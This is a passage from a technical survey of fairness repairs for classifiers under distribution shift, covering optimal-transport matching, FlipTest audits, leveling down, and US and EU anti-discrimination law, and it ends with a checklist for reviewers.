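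In their experiments they fixed the radius. They drew 1,000 records from a dataset of home-equity credit applications, trained a support vector machine, and compared the sample's worst gap at δ = 0.01 with the gap on the full dataset. Over 10,000 repetitions the worst gap usually exceeded the full-data gap, as intended. The experiment had no second population, so it tests protection against sampling error only. On eight datasets, they also found that measured fairness varied widely from one sample of 1,000 to the next. Some variation is unavoidable, since with 500 people per group and acceptance rates near one half, the parity gap has a standard error of about 0.03.

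An auditor concerned about real shifts could measure how far the population has moved in the past, for instance between last year's and this year's applicants within each group and label, and set δ to at least that distance.

### When base rates change within groups

The certificate keeps every group's base rate fixed. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies the opposite case, where P(Y | S) changes and P(X | S, Y) stays the same. For example, a recession might leave fewer people in A able to repay, while the features of those who can repay keep the same distribution.

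Equalized odds then carries over exactly. It compares acceptance rates among people with the same group and label, and neither their inputs nor the classifier has changed. Equality of opportunity carries over for the same reason. Parity generally does not, because a group's acceptance rate depends on its base rate π:

acceptance rate = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

TPR is the acceptance rate among people who would repay, and FPR is the rate among those who would not. Suppose these are 0.8 and 0.2 in both groups and half of each group would repay. The lender then accepts half of each group. If A's base rate falls to 0.3, its acceptance rate falls to 0.38, which creates a parity gap of 0.12 although the lender has changed nothing. The share of accepted applicants in A who repay also falls, from 80% to 63%.

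Parity survives the change only if the product of TPR − FPR and the change in base rate is the same in both groups, as it is when the classifier is useless in both (TPR = FPR). Asiaee and Aryan also remark that parity is safe when both base rates change by the same factor, but this contradicts their theorem. Suppose B has a base rate of 0.2, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.4, so that the lender accepts half of B as well. Halving both groups' original base rates then breaks parity, with acceptance rates of 0.35 in A and 0.45 in B.

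They restore parity without target labels, but they need each person's group:

1. Estimate each group's new base rate from unlabeled people. One way is to solve the formula above for π. In the example, (0.38 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3.
2. Correct the scores by multiplying each person's odds of repaying by the ratio of the group's new odds to its old ones. A score of 0.5 in A becomes 0.3.
3. Choose a cut-off for each group so that the acceptance rates match. Among the acceptance rates that are possible, take the one with the lowest estimated error.

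They tested this on the Adult data, resampled so that the base rates changed as the theory assumes:

| New base rates in the two groups | Parity gap, old classifier | Parity gap, adjusted | Accuracy, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.149 | 0.004 | 85.0% |
| 0.15 and 0.40 | 0.189 | 0.013 | 82.1% |
| 0.08 and 0.45 | 0.216 | 0.006 | 80.6% |

The old classifier's accuracy was 85.5% in the first case and 84.6% in the second. In a simulation, the adjustment reduced the parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020, but choosing new cut-offs on the uncorrected scores reduced it almost as much, to 0.023. Parity depends only on acceptance rates, which can be measured without labels, so the corrected scores mainly help to choose an accurate cut-off. The adjustment also raised the equalized odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15.

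Resampling guarantees that P(X | S, Y) stays the same, so these tests can't show how often real populations behave that way.

For parity, the Wasserstein certificate can cover changing base rates if the auditor leaves the label out of the records. A change of Δπ in a group's base rate then moves the group's inputs by a W1 distance of Δπ times the distance between its good and bad borrowers. If that distance is 0.4 in group A, a change of 0.2 in A's base rate moves A's inputs by 0.08. If A is half the population, the certificate's radius must be at least 0.04 to cover this change.

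### When the group shares change

The remaining part is P(S). Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, keep everything within each group fixed and let group 1's share π of the population vary. If the model accepts a share r₀ of group 0 and r₁ of group 1, the overall acceptance rate is

r₀ + π · (r₁ − r₀)

In their example, the model accepts 80% of one group and 40% of the other, so the overall rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as π goes from 0 to 1. The size of the slope is the parity gap, so the overall rate is the same for every mix of groups exactly when parity holds. Similarly, equality of opportunity corresponds to an acceptance rate among people who deserve a favorable decision that stays the same as the mix of groups among them varies.

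The gap between the groups' acceptance rates stays at 0.4 when only the group shares change, so a lender that met parity in the original population still meets it in the new one. The lender's overall acceptance rate does change. If A's share could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, a gap of 0.4 means the overall rate could vary by 0.08. Taturyan and colleagues constrain the variance of this rate over plausible shares when they train a classifier.

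The barycenter repair behaves similarly. In the salary example, where A is a quarter of the workers, the repair moves medians of 30,000 and 40,000 to 37,500 without changing the total payroll. If A's share grows to half and the gap is 10,000 at every rank, the old repair still satisfies parity, but it now raises the average salary by 2,500. The most accurate common median would then be 35,000.

### From the available labels to a method

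The inputs of the new population are usually available. The choice of method then depends on which labels come with them.

| Labels in the new population | Method | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Y and S | Measure the gap there, then repair or retrain on the new data | An honest sample |
| S only, parity wanted | Recompute each group's cut-offs or ranks from the new people | Nothing beyond a representative sample |
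| S only, equality of opportunity wanted | Keep the classifier | P(X \| S, Y) unchanged, reliable source labels |
| Y only | Learn S from another dataset, with a W1 term if the texts or records differ much | P(S \| X) unchanged, similar group shares |
| Neither | Adapt the model for Y and learn S elsewhere | Both of the above conditions for S, and the same two for Y |
| No data at all yet | Certify the current model within a radius | A realistic radius, and unchanged base rates unless the criterion is parity |

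Suppose a lender has full records in its home region, where half of each group, A and B, repays. Its decisions there have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. In a new region, it knows each applicant's group but has no repayment records. It accepts 50% of group B, as before, but only 38% of group A.

If the lender wants parity, it can lower A's cut-off or raise B's until the rates match, whatever caused the drop. If it wants equality of opportunity, the right response depends on the cause. Under the assumption of Asiaee and Aryan, 30% of A would repay, the classifier still accepts 80% of them, and the lender should keep A's cut-off as it is. Under covariate shift, an accepted applicant is still 80% likely to repay and a refused one 20% likely. Then about 43% of A would repay, the classifier accepts only 71% of them, and the lender should lower A's cut-off.

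Both explanations fit the unlabeled data, but under one, 63% of accepted applicants from A would repay, and under the other, 80% would. With 100 loans to these applicants, the standard error of the repayment rate is under 5 points, so the lender can tell which explanation is right from its first loans in the region, without lending to anyone it would have refused.

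## Checking who is affected and whether the law allows the repair

Most of the repairs described so far match people by rank, so whoever is two thirds of the way up group A gets the same score as whoever is two thirds of the way up group B. This assumes that people of equal rank within their groups deserve equal scores.

### When equal ranks deserve equal scores

The assumption that people with equal ranks within their groups have equal quality is exactly right under two conditions. The true quality, such as the ability to repay, must have the same distribution in both groups. The records may distort it differently in each group, for example by taking 20 points off every member of one group, but they must not change the order of people within a group. The repair then gives equal scores to people who are equally good.

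Noise makes the assumption false even when the groups are equally good. Suppose true quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, and the test measures it perfectly in group B but adds random error with standard deviation 1 in group A. Someone who scores two standard deviations above the mean in B has a quality of 2, while people at the same rank in A have an average quality of only 1.41, because luck explains part of a very high score. The repair gives them all the same score. It also gives A's lowest scorers the same score as people in B whose average quality is lower.

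Matching people by rank can also ignore what a feature means. In *FlipTest*, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) simulated two groups, the second with more prior arrests than the first. Rank matching pairs people with one arrest in the first group with people who have two to four in the second. This makes sense if the police arrest members of the second group more often for the same behavior. If arrests reflect behavior equally well in both groups, it makes more sense to compare people with the same number of arrests.

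A repair by rank also doesn't account for who was harmed. Suppose the lender's records undervalue only immigrants, and the only immigrant among A's three applicants scores 0.2 but deserves 0.6. The barycenter raises all three scores by 0.1. The immigrant now has 0.3 and still gets no loan, while the other two gain 0.1 even though the records didn't undervalue them. Everyone in B loses 0.1, including any immigrants there.

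The repair can hurt a group it was meant to help. Zehlike and colleagues warn that if a usually disadvantaged group happens to score better than the barycenter, the repair lowers its scores. They advise checking each group's raw scores before repairing them.

### Many repairs reach the same parity

In the running example, the repaired scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in both groups. There are six ways to assign these scores to each group's applicants, so 36 repairs satisfy parity exactly. The repair that keeps everyone's rank has an average squared movement of 0.01, while the one that reverses the ranks in both groups, giving the highest score to each group's lowest-ranked applicant, has an average of 0.117. A measure that compares only the groups' repaired scores gives the same value for both repairs.

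Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fairness Through Matching* that every model that satisfies parity pairs people in this way, whether or not its developers intended it. For any such model, a transport map T matches each person in one group to someone in the other who gets the same prediction. In their example, both groups' inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One model accepts everyone above ½. Another accepts those above ½ in one group and those below ½ in the other. Both accept half of each group, but the first matches people with identical inputs and the second matches people ½ apart.

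They measure the disagreement between matched people by

average over group s of |f(x, s) − f(T(x), s′)|

where s′ is the other group. If this is at most δ for any transport map at all, the W1 distance between the groups' predictions is at most δ too, because pairing the predictions of matched people is itself a transport plan. A developer can therefore choose a sensible map first and then add the disagreement to the training loss as a penalty. In practice the program takes equal-sized batches from the two groups, finds the best matching between them, and penalizes the average difference in prediction within pairs.

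Kim and colleagues propose two maps. The first minimizes the squared distance between matched people's inputs. The second also penalizes matching people with different labels, which moves the model toward equalized odds. On the Adult data with a parity gap of 0.033, the second map raised accuracy from 80.6% to 81.0% and cut the difference in true positive rates from 0.052 to 0.043, but it matched people whose inputs were further apart.

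The first map is meant to protect subsets of people, such as older applicants, whom a model can treat unequally even when it satisfies parity overall. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the acceptance rates of men and women within four subsets. Within each dataset, all the models had the same overall gap in average predictions.

| Subset | Fairness constraint | Penalty on the average gap | Adversary | Matching |
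|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, older | 7.3 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| German credit, younger | 11.8 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| Dutch census, married | 25.8 | 37.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 |
| Dutch census, not married | 6.1 | 13.1 | 9.5 | 6.8 |

Matching gave the smallest gap in three of the four subsets. The German test sets have only 200 people and standard errors of 1.3 to 4.7 points, so the Dutch figures are better evidence. Even with matching, the gap among married people was 20 points.

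Kim and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap within a subset, and this bound grows with the distance between matched people. The printed bound uses the average distance over the whole group, but the proof requires the average over the subset, which can be larger. Small subsets therefore get weaker protection than the theorem states.

### Transport maps read as counterfactuals

Matching a woman with a man seems to show how the model would have treated her if she had been a man. Changing only her recorded sex gives a poor answer because other features depend on sex. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a man who concludes that as a woman he would be 190 cm tall and weigh 85 kg. Transport instead produces a typical member of the other group. In *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals* (2025), a woman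 who is 5'4" corresponds to a man of, say, 5'10".

FlipTest uses such pairs to audit a classifier. It maps each woman to a man and collects the women who receive a different decision from their match. One "flipset" contains the women the model favored over their match, and the other contains those it disfavored. With an exact map and groups of equal size, the two flipsets are the same size if and only if parity holds, so a model can pass a parity test and still have two large flipsets.

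Black and colleagues tried this on a simulated hiring model trained to equalize hiring rates. It hired 27% of the men and 30% of the women. Among 10,000 women, the model rejected 715 whose match it hired and hired 1,215 whose match it rejected. The 715 disfavored women tended to have shorter hair and more work experience than the average woman. The model had learned to use hair length as a stand-in for sex, which harmed short-haired women and favored long-haired men.

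Some of those flips come from errors in the map. With an exact map, the sizes of the two flipsets would differ by the gap in hires, about 300, but they differ by 500. Black and colleagues approximate the map with a neural network because they found that exact maps change drastically from sample to sample. As a benchmark, they mapped a distribution to itself. An exact map would flip nobody in a large sample, but theirs gave flipsets of 167 and 148 out of 10,000.

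The FlipTest paper makes no causal claim for its method and treats the flipsets as a starting point for investigation. It also points out that discrimination law in many countries does not require proof that the protected characteristic caused the outcome, so a purely causal test can miss unlawful discrimination.

De Lara and colleagues show that the W2 map gives the same counterfactuals as some causal models, including linear additive ones. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models with normal noise. In these models, group membership may shift every feature and rescale the noise by one common factor, but it may not change how the features influence one another.

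When that last condition fails, the transport counterfactual can be wrong. In the earlier example, both coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1 in each group, and their correlation is 0.8 in A and −0.8 in B. Suppose the first coordinate is education, the second is income, and education affects income. Someone in A with education 1 and income 0.8 has the income expected at that level of education. In B the same person would have education 1 and income −0.8. The W2 map instead sends them to education 0.6 and income 0, so it changes their education even though education has the same distribution in both groups.

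A map that follows the causal order gets this right by matching ranks for education first, then ranks for income among people with the same education. This is the Knothe–Rosenblatt map, and *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) proves that it is the only monotone transport valid for causal models without feedback loops in general. The analyst has to supply the order. If income affected education instead, the same person would correspond to education −0.28 and income 0.8.

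One argument for monotone maps is causal. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that they prevent rank inversions, so nobody overtakes another person merely because both changed group. This again requires the rank assumption, here in causal form, that whatever hidden factor orders people does so in the same way in both groups.

### Parity among people of equal ability

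*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* uses a simpler causal model. Every student has a hidden ability V. Ability and group produce the observed features, such as homework marks, and those features produce the later grade. To predict the grade a student would get if they belonged to another group, the method works out the student's ability, randomly draws new features from those of students in the other group with the same ability, and predicts a grade from them.

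A predictor is counterfactually fair if this switch leaves the distribution of its predictions unchanged. The paper proves that this condition is equivalent to parity among people of equal ability. Applying the barycenter repair separately at each level of ability therefore gives the most accurate fair predictor.

The result depends on two assumptions: that ability is independent of the group, and that a known function recovers ability from the features and the group. The first is close to the "we're all equal" position, because it attributes every difference between groups to something other than ability. The second cannot be tested directly, since nobody observes ability.

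The method also needs a lot of data. It divides ability into intervals and repairs predictions within each. For 10,000 people in two groups, its formula gives about 15 intervals if the distributions change at a moderate rate, so a minority of 10% has about 67 people per interval. If predictions lie between −1 and 1, the guaranteed limit on unfairness at this size is about 5.5, which is uninformative because unfairness can't exceed 1.

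### Leveling down

Parity can also come from making one group worse off while helping nobody. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the leveling-down objection to equality. It arises in the running example if the lender requires scores above 0.5:

| Applicant | Score before | Loan before | Score after | Loan after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | No | 0.3 | No |
| A | 0.4 | No | 0.5 | No |
| A | 0.6 | Yes | 0.7 | Yes |
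| B | 0.4 | No | 0.3 | No |
| B | 0.6 | Yes | 0.5 | No |
| B | 0.8 | Yes | 0.7 | Yes |

Parity holds, but one applicant in B loses a loan and nobody in A gains one.

The lender could have avoided this by also accepting scores of exactly 0.5. A's middle applicant would then gain a loan and nobody would lose one. If the original scores are the true repayment probabilities, the two rules are equally accurate, so accuracy is no reason to prefer the one that takes a loan away. Moving A's scores onto B's distribution would also protect everyone in B, but the squared error would be higher.

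Defenders of repair have two good replies. When places are limited, as in college admissions, a place that one group loses goes to someone in the other. And when past bias inflated B's scores, lowering them corrects an error. Neither reply justifies lowering one group's risk scores to match another's in a hospital that has enough monitoring beds, because patients who need monitoring would lose it and no one would benefit.

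### What US law allows

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that an employer could not require a high school diploma and test scores for its better jobs, because these requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate and had no proven link to job performance. The requirements were unlawful whatever the employer intended. This ruling is the origin of disparate impact. Under the enforcement agencies' 80% rule, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 starts an inquiry, but the employer can still justify the practice as a business necessity.

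Using people's group to correct a disparity can be unlawful too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the case behind the firefighter data, New Haven discarded the results of its promotion exams because white candidates had done much better. The Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination. To discard results for this reason, an employer needs strong evidence that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact, and a low ratio alone is not enough.

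For employment tests, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 goes further. It forbids employers to adjust scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to race norming, in which the US Employment Service reported applicants' percentile ranks within their own racial group. That practice is very nearly the rank repair described here. An American employer who applied the barycenter repair to applicants' test scores by race or sex would violate the statute.

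Zehlike and colleagues stress that courts leave more freedom at the design stage, before anyone has a result. An employer can choose different inputs, or train a model with a fairness penalty so that it scores people without using their group. Zehlike and colleagues wrote about American admissions law before *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at two universities. A college can no longer rely on the individual review that earlier decisions accepted.

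Federal enforcement against disparate impact weakened in 2025. An April executive order directed agencies to give such cases low priority. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule under which the main federal law on credit discrimination would not cover disparate impact. Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Agency rules change faster than statutes, so a lender needs to check which version is in force.

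### A movable target for EU law

EU law calls the corresponding concept indirect discrimination. Zehlike and colleagues report that legal scholars put the warning threshold at about 75%. A practice that falls below it can still be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. Zehlike and colleagues argue that decision makers should be able to adjust the disparity continuously, because its size counts in that judgment. Their method moves each group's scores a fraction θ of the way to the barycenter, and θ can differ between groups.

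They illustrate this with a college that admits the top half of its applicants. Group A's scores lie between 0 and 0.5 and group B's between 0.5 and 1. If the scores are spread evenly, the college admits a share θ/2 of A and 1 − θ/2 of B, so

disparate impact ratio = θ / (2 − θ)

A halfway repair gives a ratio of only 1/3. Reaching 0.75 takes θ = 0.86, and reaching 0.8 takes θ = 0.89.

Choosing a value of θ does not guarantee the intended result. Zehlike and colleagues tested their program on 100,000 simulated people in six equal groups. Without repair, the most disadvantaged group reached 80% of its proportional share only when the decision maker selected the top 95,000. Full repair should have produced parity at every cut-off, but the group still didn't reach 80% until the top 91,000 were selected. They attribute the program's weaknesses to groups that are small or have little variation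 in their scores. Whatever the cause here, a decision maker has to measure the ratio after the repair.

The Court of Justice of the European Union also limits corrections at the selection stage. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected an automatic and unconditional preference for one sex, and in *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a preference that left room for individual circumstances. Zehlike and colleagues argue that their method can satisfy these rulings if a human can overrule the result, because it starts from each candidate's own score and sets no quota. The claim about quotas is weak at θ = 1, because every cut-off then selects the same share of each group. The human reviewer would also have to change the outcome sometimes.

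In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU Court of Justice ruled that sex may not determine insurance premiums. Zehlike and colleagues suggest moving men's and women's risk scores fully onto their barycenter, which would give both groups the same distribution of premiums. But a man and a woman with the same raw score would then pay different premiums because of their sex, which is arguably what the ruling forbids. A model that satisfies parity without using sex when setting premiums would avoid this problem.

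They suggest a high θ for decisions that shape people's future or meet basic needs, such as admissions, housing and health insurance, and a lower θ for decisions that reward past performance, in which they include job applications. Hiring also shapes people's future, so the distinction leaves much to judgment, and they would like democratic debate to settle it.

Measuring or repairing a gap requires data on S, which European data protection law restricts for characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion and health. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also secure the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission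 proposed extending this permission to other AI systems. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so providers should check the current text. Permission to use data on ethnic origin to find a bias does not include permission to treat two applicants differently because of their ethnic origin.

### A checklist for reviewers

Someone who has to approve a repair can ask for the following, using the people the model will actually score:

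1. **Who moved?** List everyone whose decision changed, and compare them with the rest of their group on features such as age, income and place of birth. Repeat this for combinations of sensitive attributes. Repairing two random halves of one group shows how many changes are noise.
2. **By how much?** Look at the largest changes as well as the average. Find people with equal original scores whose repaired scores differ most. If another repair reaches the same parity with less movement, ask why the developer did not use it.
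3. **In which direction?** Count the gains and losses in each group separately. If the gap closed only because one group lost, try another cut-off or target.
4. **What justifies it?** Ask for evidence that the original scores were biased, such as repayment records for a random sample of refused applicants. Check that the bias affected the whole group and preserved its order. If the developer describes matched people as counterfactuals, ask for the causal order behind the matching.
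5. **Does the law allow it?** Record whether the repair uses the group when it scores people, whether anyone already had a result when it was applied, and who has the authority to overrule it.
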